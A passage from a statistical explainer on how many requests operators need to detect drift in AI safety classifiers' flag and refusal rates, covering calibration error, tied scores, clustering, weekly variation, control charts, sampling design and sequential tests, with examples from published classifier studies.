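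| 5,000 | 5 | 0 or 1 | 29% | 91% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4 or fewer | 44% | Over 99% | 100% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 12 or fewer | 79% | Over 99% | 100% |

A sample of 3,000 requests is enough to detect that a classifier has stopped flagging entirely, but not that its flag rate has halved. Detecting a halved rate with 80% power takes about 19,500 requests.

Many realistic checks fall in the first row or below it. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random requests has a 37% chance of finding no flags when the budget holds. A customer who sends 100 requests a day would have to wait a month before seeing no flags was meaningful evidence that the flag rate had dropped. Pooling small traffic streams raises the expected count, but it can hide a failure in any one of them. If an analyst pools ten streams that should each produce two flags, and the classifier stops flagging on one, the expected total drops only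 from 20 to 18, and the test has a 9% chance of raising an alarm.

### The 5,000-conversation study

The January 2025 study *Constitutional Classifiers* reported a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, which came to only about 19 of 5,000 conversations. With a budget of 0.38%, the smallest relative rise that a new sample of that size would reliably detect is about 70% by the general formula. The exact two-sided test is a little less sensitive. It triggers an alarm at 29 or more flags, or at 10 or fewer, and reaches 80% power when the rate has risen by about 76%, to 0.67%.

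A budget of 0.05%, the successor system's production rate, would leave only 2.5 expected flags in 5,000 conversations. A classifier flagging at that rate would produce zero flags 8% of the time, so a classifier that had stopped flagging altogether would pass the check. The operator would need about 6,000 conversations to detect the failure.

Anthropic described the 0.38-point rise as not statistically significant when it announced *Constitutional Classifiers* on 3 February 2025. It calculated the error bars using the normal approximation for a single proportion. Whether that description is right depends on how the researchers compared the guarded model with the unguarded one.

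The model refuses some requests even without the classifiers. If the two rates had come from independent samples of 5,000 conversations each, these refusals would have added random variation to both. A difference of 0.38 points would then not be significant at the two-sided 5% level if the unguarded model refused more than about 0.8% of conversations.

But the researchers may have compared the two systems on the same responses. The paper describes this procedure for a separate set of 1,000 chemistry-related queries. The researchers generated one response per query, and the model refused 3.6% of them. They then ran the classifiers on the same inputs and outputs, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. The paper does not state whether they did the same with the 5,000 conversations.

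If they did, the results come in pairs, and the appropriate tool is McNemar's test. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of evaluation methods for clinical AI, lists the comparison of two classifiers on one dataset among its uses. The test ignores every conversation with the same outcome under both systems. Let b be the number of conversations that only the guarded system refuses, and c the number that only the unguarded one refuses. If the two systems have the same refusal rate, each of these conversations is equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the test statistic as

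z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

With 19 extra refusals and none in the other direction, z is 4.4. The exact two-sided probability of a split this lopsided is about one in 260,000, which would be very strong evidence of a rise.

Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact version of McNemar's test, whose false-alarm rate averaged about 2% across 9,595 scenarios when the target was 5%. They prefer the formula above or a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result in each direction. With five extra refusals, all in one direction, the exact p-value is 0.063 and the mid-p value is 0.031, so only the mid-p result is significant at the 5% level. With 19 extra refusals, the choice between them makes no practical difference.

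On a fixed set of responses, the classifiers can add refusals but can't remove any, so c is zero by construction and even one extra refusal would show that the rate had gone up. Estimating the size of the increase is therefore more useful than testing its significance. For 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.23% to 0.59%.

The result may differ if the researchers generated new responses for the guarded system. A language model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, so some conversations would move in each direction and 19 would be only the net difference. If 57 conversations moved one way and 38 the other, the net rise would still be 19, but z would be 1.95, just below the 1.96 needed for significance, and Anthropic's description would be correct.

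## What if the budget itself was estimated from a sample?

The tests so far assume that the classifier's true flag rate exactly matched the budget at launch. In practice, an operator who wants a flag rate of 0.1% usually picks a score threshold that flags 0.1% of some sample, so the true rate depends on which items were in that sample. With a sample of 10,000, the true rate could easily be 0.07% or 0.14% at launch, before any drift.

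### From a threshold to a flag rate

Many classifiers give each request a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator scores a calibration sample of n items, sorts the scores, and puts the threshold at the k-th highest, where k is n times the budget. For 10,000 items and a budget of 0.1%, k is 10. (The item that sits on the threshold counts as one of the ten.)

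Suppose that scores are continuous, so no two items tie, and that the calibration items and later requests are independent draws from the same population. For each item, take the share of the population that scores higher. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the scores look like, since 5% of items are always in the top 5%. The true flag rate is the share above the threshold, which makes it the k-th smallest of n numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. It is at most t exactly when at least k of those numbers are at most t, so

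P(flag rate ≤ t) = Σ C(n, j) · t^j · (1 − t)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n.

The flag rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, state the result for the share of items below the threshold, which is one minus the flag rate. The flag rate's mean is k/(n + 1), which is almost exactly the budget. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as p0(1 − p0)/(n + 2), so for a low budget the standard deviation is about the mean divided by √k.

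For a budget of 0.1% and k = 10, the 95% range for the true rate is about 0.05% to 0.17%. The table shows how this range narrows with more calibration data.

| Calibration items | k | 95% range of the true flag rate | Chance of starting at least 20% off budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.37% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.048% to 0.171% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.081% to 0.121% | 4.5% |
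| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% | Under 0.1% |

An operator who calibrates on 10,000 items is more likely than not to launch with a deviation as large as the one in the running example.

An experiment with real scores gives similar results. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a phishing classifier to flag 1% of legitimate emails, using calibration sets of different sizes. The flag rate on test emails averaged 0.6% for every size, but its standard deviation across calibration sets was 0.6 percentage points for sets of 100 emails, 0.3 for 500 and 0.2 for 1,000. These are about 100%, 50% and 33% of the average, close to the 100%, 45% and 32% predicted by 1/√k. The match is rougher than it looks because the figures are rounded and all the sets came from one pool of 2,000 emails.

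If the budget is a ceiling, the operator can allow for calibration error by setting a stricter threshold. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects this to Wilks's tolerance limits, a classical method for bounding the share of a population beyond a sample value. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below 0.1%, an operator with 10,000 calibration items must set the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. The expected flag rate is then only 0.05%. With fewer than 2,995 items, even a threshold at the highest score doesn't give 95% confidence.

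### Changed since launch, or different from the declaration?

Because of calibration error, the flag rate at launch may have differed from the declared 0.1%. Testing whether the current rate matches the declaration therefore means comparing it with 0.1%, while testing whether it has changed since launch means comparing it with the actual launch rate.

Suppose calibration on 10,000 items leaves the true rate at 0.13%. About one calibration in six gives a rate at least that high. The earlier two-sided test on 207,000 requests has a 98% chance of reporting a deviation from the declared budget. The report would be correct, but an engineer who looks for a recent change in the traffic or the classifier won't find one. Conversely, a classifier that starts at 0.08% and rises to 0.1% has drifted by 25% but now meets its budget exactly.

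Even if nothing has changed since launch, the test reports a deviation about two times in three, averaged over the rates such a calibration could produce. With 100,000 calibration items, it still does so about a quarter of the time. The nominal false-alarm rate of 5% applies only when the true rate equals the budget, which a calibrated threshold doesn't guarantee. More production traffic makes these reports more frequent, because the test can detect smaller calibration errors with a larger sample.

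The calibration sample is also a poor baseline. It has k flags by construction, but the number of flags in a second sample of 10,000 items would vary because of both sampling randomness and the error in the threshold, so anything from 3 to 20 would be unremarkable. If the true rate were known to be 0.1%, the range would be 4 to 17.

The operator can get a better baseline by counting flags in production just after launch, with the threshold already fixed. For a large service, this takes almost no effort. The operator should then freeze the result, because a baseline that keeps updating can move with a slow drift and hide it.

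### Testing against a measured baseline

A measured baseline still has sampling error, so testing for a change takes more traffic than testing against a fixed budget. Let the baseline contain x0 flags in n0 requests and the later period x1 flags in n1 requests. If the true rate is the same in both periods, the best estimate of it pools the counts:

p̄ = (x0 + x1)/(n0 + n1).

Each observed rate varies around the true one, and because the periods are independent, their variances add. Under the hypothesis of no change, the difference between the observed rates has a variance of about p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n0 + 1/n1). The test statistic is therefore

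z = (x1/n1 − x0/n0) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n0 + 1/n1)),

and a two-sided 5% test reports a change when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The sample size follows from the same argument as for a fixed budget. When the two periods have the same number of requests, n in each, the result is

n = [zα · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + zβ · √(p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1))]² / (p1 − p0)².

Here p0 is the true baseline rate, p1 is the later rate, and p̄ is their average. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.12% with 80% power, n is about 431,000 requests per period, or 862,000 in total. The fixed-budget test needs 207,000. Each period needs about twice as many requests as that single sample because two counts now vary randomly instead of one.

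Estimating the budget from a sample adds less to the traffic needed if the baseline is larger than the later sample. The next table gives the later traffic needed for 80% power to detect the same rise.

| Requests in the baseline | Later requests needed |
| --- | --- |
| None (budget known exactly) | 207,000 |
| 10 million | 212,000 |
| 1 million | 267,000 |
| 500,000 | 376,000 |
| 431,000 | 431,000 |
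| 300,000 | 813,000 |
| 223,000 or fewer | No amount is enough |

As the last row shows, a baseline of 223,000 requests or fewer is too uncertain to distinguish 0.1% from 0.12% with the required power, even if the later rate is known perfectly. An operator who recorded only 100,000 requests at launch therefore can't reach that power by collecting more data afterwards. A service with ten million requests a day gets a good enough baseline on its first day, though it then needs about 2% more later traffic than it would with a fixed budget.

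An outsider who knows only the declared figure can't run this test. They can check whether the current rate matches that figure, but a mismatch could have existed since launch.

### Tied scores

The Beta result assumes that scores don't tie. Language models prompted for a probability often output only a few round numbers, so a threshold must flag either all the items tied at a score or none of them. The operator may then be unable to match the budget, however much calibration data there is.

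*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), for example, simulates AI agents that make payments, and a set of detectors gives each session a risk score. Srivastava and Paul chose thresholds that sent 10% of clean (fraud-free) training sessions to review and blocked 1%, then measured the rates on separate test sessions. They repeated the procedure three times, with new agents, traffic and thresholds each time.

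| Run | Clean sessions flagged for review (budget 0.10) | Clean sessions blocked (budget 0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.065 | 0.009 |
| Second | 0.076 | 0.019 |
| Third | 0.072 | 0.015 |

The review rate is below budget in all three runs. The first run had 1,821 clean test sessions, so a 10% budget implies about 182 flags, while the observed rate corresponds to about 118. That is five standard deviations below budget, too large a gap to be due to chance in the test sample. Srivastava and Paul did not allow the review rate to exceed its budget, so with discrete scores they had to use the next lower rate available.

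For blocking, they made the opposite choice and allowed an overshoot, because a substantial share of clean sessions had the highest possible score and the only threshold that kept the rate strictly under 1% would have blocked nothing. Two runs exceeded the budget, one of them by 90%. A monitor that tested the declared 1% would keep reporting this deviation, although it comes from the scoring scale and recalibration would not remove it. The sensible response is to declare the rate that the chosen threshold achieves.

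The same thing happened with the email classifiers. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a phishing probability, it gave only 11 distinct values. A threshold tuned on validation data to flag 1% of legitimate emails flagged 4.0% of them in the test set. A stricter rule, which counts every tied calibration item against the budget, brought this down to 0.8%, but the rate stayed at 0.8% when they raised the target to 5%. This fits the general result in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, which with ties guarantees only that such a rule will tend to flag no more than the Beta distribution implies, and it may flag far less.

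Operators can break ties at random, which brings the average rate closer to the target. For GPT-4o, which gave ten distinct scores, random tie-breaking moved the rate from 0.1% to 1.1% with a target of 1%. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw, so the same email could be flagged one day and cleared the next. Averaging three scores per email gives a finer scale but takes more compute. It raised the number of distinct values from 33 to 105, and the flag rate was 0.5%.

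Scores can also be too close together to separate reliably. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested a monitor whose scores bunched near 1, with the threshold for a 1% flag rate within a hundred-millionth of 1. Numerical noise decided some verdicts, and 17–25% of the test requests got a different verdict on a rerun. At nominal rates of 5% and 10%, the monitor flagged 4.0% and 7.2%.

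Combining detectors can also make the actual flag rate differ from the nominal one. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of sessions, together sent 47% to review, compared with the 52% expected if they had been independent. They therefore fitted the budget to the combined score. At a budget of 0.1% per detector, seven independent detectors would together flag about 0.7% of requests.

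### Sampling error and a different population

A larger calibration sample reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct for differences between the calibration data and production traffic. For example, Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. By the Beta result, the true rate on similar WildChat prompts should be between about 0.8% and 1.2%, if scores don't tie. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat, another public collection, which he filtered the same way. Among other differences, 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS-Chat prompts.

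Ramos and colleagues distinguish a change in the later traffic, which shifts the rate that a given threshold produces, from dependence among the calibration items, which changes the Beta distribution itself. Bista and colleagues state a general bound for the effect of a traffic change. If no event differs in probability by more than ε between the two populations, the expected flag rate is at most the target plus ε. A difference of one request per thousand is small against a 10% budget, but it could double the flag rate when the budget is 0.1%.

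Anthropic's published figures raise the same question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems and gives a production refusal rate for each, but it doesn't state the same calibration for all of them. (An exchange classifier, in the table, judges the model's output together with the user's input.)

| System | Calibration on WildChat stated for it | Refusal rate in production |
| --- | --- | --- |
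| Last generation | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.1% for the second stage used alone | 0.036% |
| Production grade | None | 0.050% |

All four rates are below 0.1%, but only the first two can be compared directly with the calibration. The cascade's second stage receives only what the first stage passes on, so the whole system can't flag more than the second stage would alone. The production-grade system has no stated target to compare with 0.050%.

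Calibration error could explain the 0.073% rate, but the paper doesn't give the size of the WildChat sample. If the sample had 10,000 items, about one calibration in five would produce a rate that low. Only about one in 170 would produce a rate as low as the exchange classifier's 0.038%, so a difference between WildChat and production traffic would more likely explain that rate. With a sample of 1,000, neither rate would be unusual.

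It doesn't give traffic counts for the production rates either, so readers can't calculate their sampling error. The measurement period is also unclear, because the main text describes a month-long shadow deployment for the production-grade system, while an appendix attributes the production rates to the first week after deployment. The systems also guarded different models in the paper's tests. If the production figures come from those models' traffic, the users may have differed too.

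An operator could test this by applying the frozen threshold to fresh WildChat prompts. If the flag rate is close to 0.1%, the calibration was sound and production traffic differs from WildChat. If it is closer to 0.04%, the original sample was unrepresentative of WildChat. Distinguishing these two rates with 80% power would take about 16,000 prompts.

The original *Constitutional Classifiers* used a looser kind of calibration. Its researchers tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most harmful traffic within three limits on false positives:

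- at most 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on multi-turn WildChat conversations
- at most 5% on single-turn WildChat queries
- at most 5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals

These are ceilings on test sets, not forecasts for production, where the refusal rate rose by 0.38 points in the study of 5,000 conversations. Choosing the best of many combinations also introduces a bias. A combination that flags too few items in the calibration data by chance is more likely to stay within the limits, so the chosen combination's true rate will tend to be somewhat higher than its measured rate. A fresh sample from the same population, not used to make the choice, would give an unbiased estimate.

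## How do clustering, ordinary variation and the choice of sample change the answer?

The figure of 207,000 requests assumes that requests are independent and that the flag rate stays constant unless something has gone wrong. In real traffic, flags cluster, and the rate varies from week to week even when nothing is wrong. Moderate clustering doubles the number of requests needed. Weekly variation may make a 20% rise undetectable in any single week, whatever the volume of traffic.

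### Clusters and the design effect

Requests from one source tend to resemble each other. Users ask follow-up questions, and each new request in a chat often includes the earlier conversation, so a passage that triggered the classifier once can trigger it again. An automated job may send the same template thousands of times, changing only a name or date. If the classifier flags one of these requests, it will probably flag most of the others.

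The within-cluster correlation r measures this resemblance. It is 0 if requests in a cluster are independent, and 1 if the classifier always flags either the whole cluster or none of it. In a cluster of c requests, the variance of the flag count has c terms of p(1 − p), one for each request, and c(c − 1) terms of r · p(1 − p), one for each ordered pair. The total is

c · p(1 − p) · [1 + (c − 1)r].

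The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Clustering multiplies the variance, and therefore the required sample size, by this factor. For sessions of 20 requests with r = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the running example needs about 404,000 requests instead of 207,000.

When flags are rare, a correlation of 0.05 is strong. If the classifier has flagged one request in a session, the probability that it flags another given request in that session is p + r(1 − p), or 5.1%, compared with 0.1% for a request picked at random.

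When flags are rare, an operator can estimate the design effect from the flags alone. It is roughly Σx²/Σx, where x is the number of flags in a session and both sums run over all sessions. Suppose a log contains 200 flags, of which 150 come from separate sessions and 50 come from a single session in which a job kept resending a blocked request. The design effect is about 13, so the 200 flags carry about as much information as 15 independent ones.

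When cluster sizes are unequal, the formula uses Σc²/Σc in place of the average size. If 99 sessions have 10 requests each and one job has 1,000, the average size is about 20, but Σc²/Σc is 507. With r at 0.05 throughout, the design effect is about 26, rather than the 1.95 calculated from the average size.

The size of r depends on what the items in a cluster have in common. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated the correlation for correct answers in two language-model benchmarks. It was about 0.74 among variants of the same maths template and 0.037 among coding tasks from the same software repository. With 100 maths problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. Even with the weaker correlation, 40 coding tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information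 as 26 drawn at random. An automated job that fills in a template is probably closer to the maths case, while a customer with varied work is probably closer to the coding case.

### Error bars for clustered flags

An analyst who already has the data can calculate the error without assuming a single value of r. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a cluster-robust standard error, which adds to the usual variance the products of deviations for every pair of observations in the same cluster. For flags, it comes to

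SE² = (1/n²) · Σ (x − c · p̂)²,

where the sum runs over sessions, x is the number of flags in a session, c is the number of requests in it and p̂ is the overall flag rate. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one, which corresponds to a design effect of about 9. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

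In a cluster bootstrap, the analyst draws whole sessions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original log, then calculates the flag rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these rates gives a 95% confidence interval. The Python library *evalci* (2026) works this way. Resampling individual requests would treat those from the same session as independent, which is the error the analyst is trying to avoid.

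Both methods need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of cultural values, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 and puts the real false-alarm rate of nominal 5% tests at 8–12% with only 11–20 clusters. In Qiu's experiments, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates and 85% with ten. With a single repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because every resample was the same repository. For rare flags, the useful number of clusters is closer to the number with at least one flag, so a log of a million sessions with flags in only 12 is a small sample.

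Qiu got better results by estimating r from earlier data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the maths problems, this brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. An operator with several months of logs could do the same for a new week or a small customer.

Sessions also belong to larger clusters, such as customers. If one customer runs 1,000 nearly identical sessions, clustering by session leaves out most of the dependence, so the analyst should cluster by customer when there are enough customers.

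### The floor that ordinary variation sets

Clustering makes each request less informative, but more traffic still helps as long as it comes from new clusters. Some variation affects all of a week's traffic at once, such as when students return from holiday, a news story prompts questions about a disease, or a large customer starts a project. The true flag rate then differs from week to week even though the classifier works as intended. Overdispersion is variation beyond what independent sampling produces.

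Suppose the true weekly rate varies around p0 with a standard deviation of v · p0, so that v = 0.15 means ordinary variation of 15%. Write D for the design effect within a week. The observed rate for a week of n requests then has two sources of variance, which add:

D · p0(1 − p0)/n + v² · p0².

Dividing by p0², and dropping 1 − p0 because flags are rare, gives the relative variance:

D/m + v².

More requests increase the expected flag count m and shrink D/m, but they have no effect on v². With the false-alarm and power settings used so far, the smallest relative change that one week can reliably reveal is therefore about

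d = (zα + zβ) · √(D/m + v²) = 2.80 · √(D/m + v²).

As m grows, this approaches 2.80 · v. If weekly rates normally vary by 15%, one week of data is not enough to reliably detect a change smaller than about 42%, however many requests it contains.

| Expected flags in the week | Detectable change, constant rate | Detectable change, 15% weekly variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 28% | 51% |
| 207 | 19% | 46% |
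| 1,000 | 9% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 42% |
| 70,000 | 1% | 42% |

These figures assume no clustering within the week and the same variance before and after the change, which is why 207 flags give 19% instead of 20%. If ordinary variation grows in proportion to the rate, the smallest detectable rise is larger, about 48%.

At best, a single week of data has a 27% chance of revealing the 20% rise in the running example. A test that ignores weekly variation will seem to do much better, but only because it raises many false alarms. The ordinary two-sided test reports a deviation in 41% of normal weeks when 207 flags are expected per week, and in 96% when 70,000 are expected.

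Miller describes the same kind of limit for language-model tests. Asking a model each question several times reduces the randomness in its answers, but leaves the variation due to the choice of questions. In one worked example, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Similarly, adding requests to the same week leaves the variation between weeks.

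Adding weeks does help, since this source contributes a variance of v²/W to the average of W independent weeks. Detecting a 20% change takes five high-volume weeks if the operator knows the long-run rate exactly. If the operator has to measure that rate too, nine weeks before the change and nine after are enough, as are 17 before and six after. Detection takes longer when neighbouring weeks resemble each other, as they often do.

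If part of the variation follows the school calendar or the mix of products, the operator can lower v by adjusting for those factors. To detect a 20% change in one week, the operator would need to reduce the unexplained variation to about 7%. With ten weeks of history, the estimate of v is typically off by about a quarter.

### When large samples raise too many alarms

A service with ten million requests a day can detect changes too small to act on. With a full week's traffic, a two-sided 5% test detects a rise from 0.1% to 0.101%, or one extra flag for every hundred expected, about three times in four. The operator can avoid such alarms by deciding in advance how large a deviation matters.

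Overdispersion is harder to deal with, and quality engineers have a long history with it. Their standard tool for proportions is the p-chart, which plots the share of defective items in each period. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives its limits as

p̄ ± 3 · √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n),

where p̄ is the average share over all periods and n is the number of items in the period. A point outside the limits prompts an investigation. If sampling is the only source of variation, this happens by chance about once in 370 points.

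With large samples, the limits become so narrow that ordinary periods fall outside them. David Laney, who devised a widely used correction, describes charts whose limits "hug" the mean while the points scatter far beyond them. He adds in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)* that engineers at Western Electric knew of the problem in the 1950s.

Hospital data show how severe the problem can be. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* reproduces 20 weeks of figures from emergency departments in Britain's National Health Service, which had 266,000 to 296,000 attendances a week. Staff failed to see about 4.7% of patients within four hours. A p-chart of that share has limits of about 4.6% and 4.8%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them.

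Laney's p-prime chart estimates the extra variation from the data and widens the limits to match. The analyst first expresses each period's rate as a number of sampling standard deviations from the average:

zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄)/√(p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ).

Laney then averages the absolute differences between consecutive values of zᵢ and divides by 1.128 to convert the average into a standard deviation, σz. If sampling were the only source of variation, σz would be close to 1. Laney's limits are the p-chart's limits with their distance from the centre multiplied by σz.

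For the emergency departments, σz is 10.6, which widens the limits to about 3.4% and 6.0%, and all 20 weeks fall inside them. In the notation used for flags, σz² estimates D + m · v², so for the same ordinary variation the correction grows with the volume of traffic. The correction makes little difference when counts are low, as *The I′-chart* (2026) illustrates with deaths from bloodstream infections.

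An operator can check whether the correction is necessary by comparing the observed variation with what the binomial distribution predicts. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a project on intravenous fluids in three hospitals, made this comparison and used Laney's chart because the ratio of observed to predicted variation exceeded its 95% upper limit.

Wider limits reduce power. On the emergency data, the smallest relative change detectable in one week with 80% power rises from about 3% on the p-chart to about 35% on Laney's, although the 3% was never useful because most normal weeks raised an alarm. For a classifier with 15% weekly variation and plenty of traffic, Laney's limits lie about 45% above and below the average. A 20% rise would cross the upper limit in only about 5% of weeks, and reliable detection would require a change of about 58%. This is higher than the earlier floor of 42% because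 three-standard-deviation limits allow far fewer false alarms than a 5% test.

The correction also treats everything in the baseline as normal. If an operator sets the limits from months in which engineers repeatedly deployed faulty updates, later faulty updates are more likely to stay within those limits. Leaving out weeks with a known fault narrows the limits so that they better reflect ordinary variation.

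### Drawing a sample from the logs

An operator can count every flag, but sampling is necessary when people have to label traffic, a team replays old requests through a new classifier, or an outside auditor receives only part of a log.

In a simple random sample, every request in the log has the same chance of selection. If an auditor draws 1,000 requests from ten million, few will share a session, so clustering barely affects the estimate of that log's flag rate. *GYROval* cites the underlying econometric result that the need for a clustering adjustment depends on how the sample was drawn, not just on whether observations are correlated.

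Sampling variance is smaller when the sample is a large part of the log. For n requests out of N, the finite-population correction multiplies the variance by about 1 − n/N, so reading half of a customer's 5,000 requests halves it and reading all of them removes it. In Qiu's study, leaving out such corrections made predictions of the relative spread wrong by 13–35%.

The correction applies only to questions about the log itself. If an auditor reads all 5,000 requests in a month's log and finds five flags, the month's rate was exactly 0.1%. But drift refers to the long-run rate, which could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.23% even if requests are independent, so tests for drift should leave the correction out. Clustering still matters when the auditor reads the whole log, because the log is a clustered sample of what the customer might have sent.

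Cluster sampling draws whole sessions. This suits human reviewers, who often need the earlier messages to judge a request, but requests within a session are correlated, so each adds less information than an independent request would. With the design effect of 1.95, the 40,000 requests in 2,000 sessions of 20 give about as much information as 20,500 independent ones. Sampling whole sessions may still yield more information per hour of review if reviewers spend most of their time reading context.

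Stratified sampling divides the log into groups, such as products or topics, and draws from each separately. In the earlier illustration, chemistry makes up 1% of traffic and has a flag rate of 5%, while the rate for everything else is 0.05%. Sampling each group in proportion to its traffic reduces the required sample by only about 2%. Raising chemistry to 9% of the sample, which is the most efficient share here, reduces the required sample by about 41%.

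The analyst must then weight each group's flag rate by its share of the traffic. The weighted estimate is correct on average, at 0.0995%, but the raw flag rate in that sample would be about 0.49%, so someone who forgot the weights would report a rate about five times the budget.

The choice of weights also helps to explain a change in the flag rate. In the same illustration, growth in chemistry traffic raised the overall rate to 0.119%. With the weights from launch, the rate is still 0.0995%, so the operator can tell that the traffic changed and not the classifier.

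Weighting can't correct a sample that leaves out a group. Suppose half of all requests arrive in office hours and have a flag rate of 0.13%, and the other half have a rate of 0.07%. The service is exactly on its budget of 0.10%, but a sample taken only from office hours will show a 30% excess, however large the sample is. The same thing happens if an auditor reads only English conversations or traffic from one app. When Qiu drew all 40 coding tasks from a single repository, nine of the 12 repositories were too small to be chosen, and no weighting of the result could make up for their absence.

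Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes public datasets of conversations as skewed towards casual use, so an operator who measures a flag rate on them may learn little about flag rates for coding agents or business software.

Even two large samples from one company can give different results. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports on an Anthropic study of one million Claude.ai conversations and one million API transcripts. Anthropic estimated that Claude's success rate fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours on the API and about 19 hours on Claude.ai. A plain average of the two million records would describe overall use only if both products had the same volume of traffic.

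### Each segment needs its own calculation

A pooled flag rate can stay on budget while the rates within it move in opposite directions. If two products have equal traffic and a budget of 0.1% each, a 20% rise in one product's flag rate and a 20% fall in the other's leave the pooled rate unchanged, so adding more pooled traffic will not reveal either change.

Testing the two products separately would reveal a rise in one of them, but splitting 207,000 requests evenly leaves about 104,000 for each, which lowers the chance of detecting the rise to about one in two. For 80% power, each product needs 207,000 requests. A product with 2% of the traffic reaches that only after the whole service has handled more than ten million.

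Testing many segments also increases the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent segments and a 5% test on each, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when every segment's flag rate matches its budget. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% equally among the segments and test each at 0.5%. Each segment then needs about 347,000 requests, or about 3.5 million in total. An operator who can't collect that many may do better to test a few segments where a change would matter most.

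### The August 2026 change to Fable 5

Anthropic's update of Fable 5's biology classifier on 7 August 2026 was a large change in one segment, but it was deliberate, so it doesn't count as drift. Anthropic wrote that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and accepted many false positives. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its product surfaces.

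A change that large is easy to confirm. If fallbacks are independent and the earlier rate is known, a segment that would have had eight biology fallbacks without the update gives about 88% power. Most products could therefore check the reduction separately. This is worthwhile because a product used mainly by researchers should see a smaller reduction than a consumer app. Anthropic said that users should see far fewer fallbacks on everyday health and educational questions, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to another model. In an invented example, an overall 85% reduction could combine a 90% cut in a product with four-fifths of the fallbacks and a 65% cut in a product with the rest.

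The effect on the total flag rate depends on what share of flags concern biology. Anthropic had given a single launch figure for all topics, less than 5% of sessions. If biology accounted for a fifth of all flags, an 85% cut in biology flags would lower the total by 17%. A simultaneous rise of about 21% in every other kind of flag would cancel that out, so an intended change could hide an unintended one as large as that in the running example.

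After such an update, the operator needs a new baseline for biology, and later drift is harder to detect. The rate is now 15% of what it was, so the operator needs 6.7 times as much traffic to expect the same number of flags. If biology fallbacks had run at 0.1% of requests before the update, they would now run at 0.015%, and detecting a 20% rise would take about 1.4 million requests.

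## How can a flag rate be watched continuously without constant false alarms?

Each test so far gives one result for one sample. An operator who wants to catch drift soon after it begins has to test repeatedly, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test. If weekly tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Sequential methods keep false alarms rare by setting the alarm threshold for the whole monitoring period, but a stricter threshold also delays detection of real changes.

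### Repeated tests and repeated looks

The 93% is 1 − 0.95^52, and a year of weekly tests at the 5% level produces 2.6 false alarms on average. The operator could apply the Bonferroni correction to weeks instead of segments and test each week at about 0.1%. An 80% chance of detecting the 20% rise in a given week would then require about 446,000 requests a week instead of 207,000.

An analyst may instead add each week's traffic to everything since launch and test the running total. Successive totals share most of their data, so false alarms tend to cluster, and 52 weekly tests at the 5% level have about a 32% chance of producing at least one. That chance approaches 100% if the testing never stops. The running total is also slow to show a recent change. If the flag rate rises by 20% after a year on budget, the cumulative rate four weeks later is only 1.4% above budget.

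### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the analyst check after every request without inflating the false-alarm rate. The analyst names two rates in advance, here 0.1% and 0.12%, and keeps a score of how much better the second one explains the traffic. Each flag adds ln(0.0012/0.001), or 0.182, and each unflagged request subtracts 0.0002. If the classifier has produced x flags in traffic where the budget implies m, the score is about

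S = 0.182x − 0.2m.

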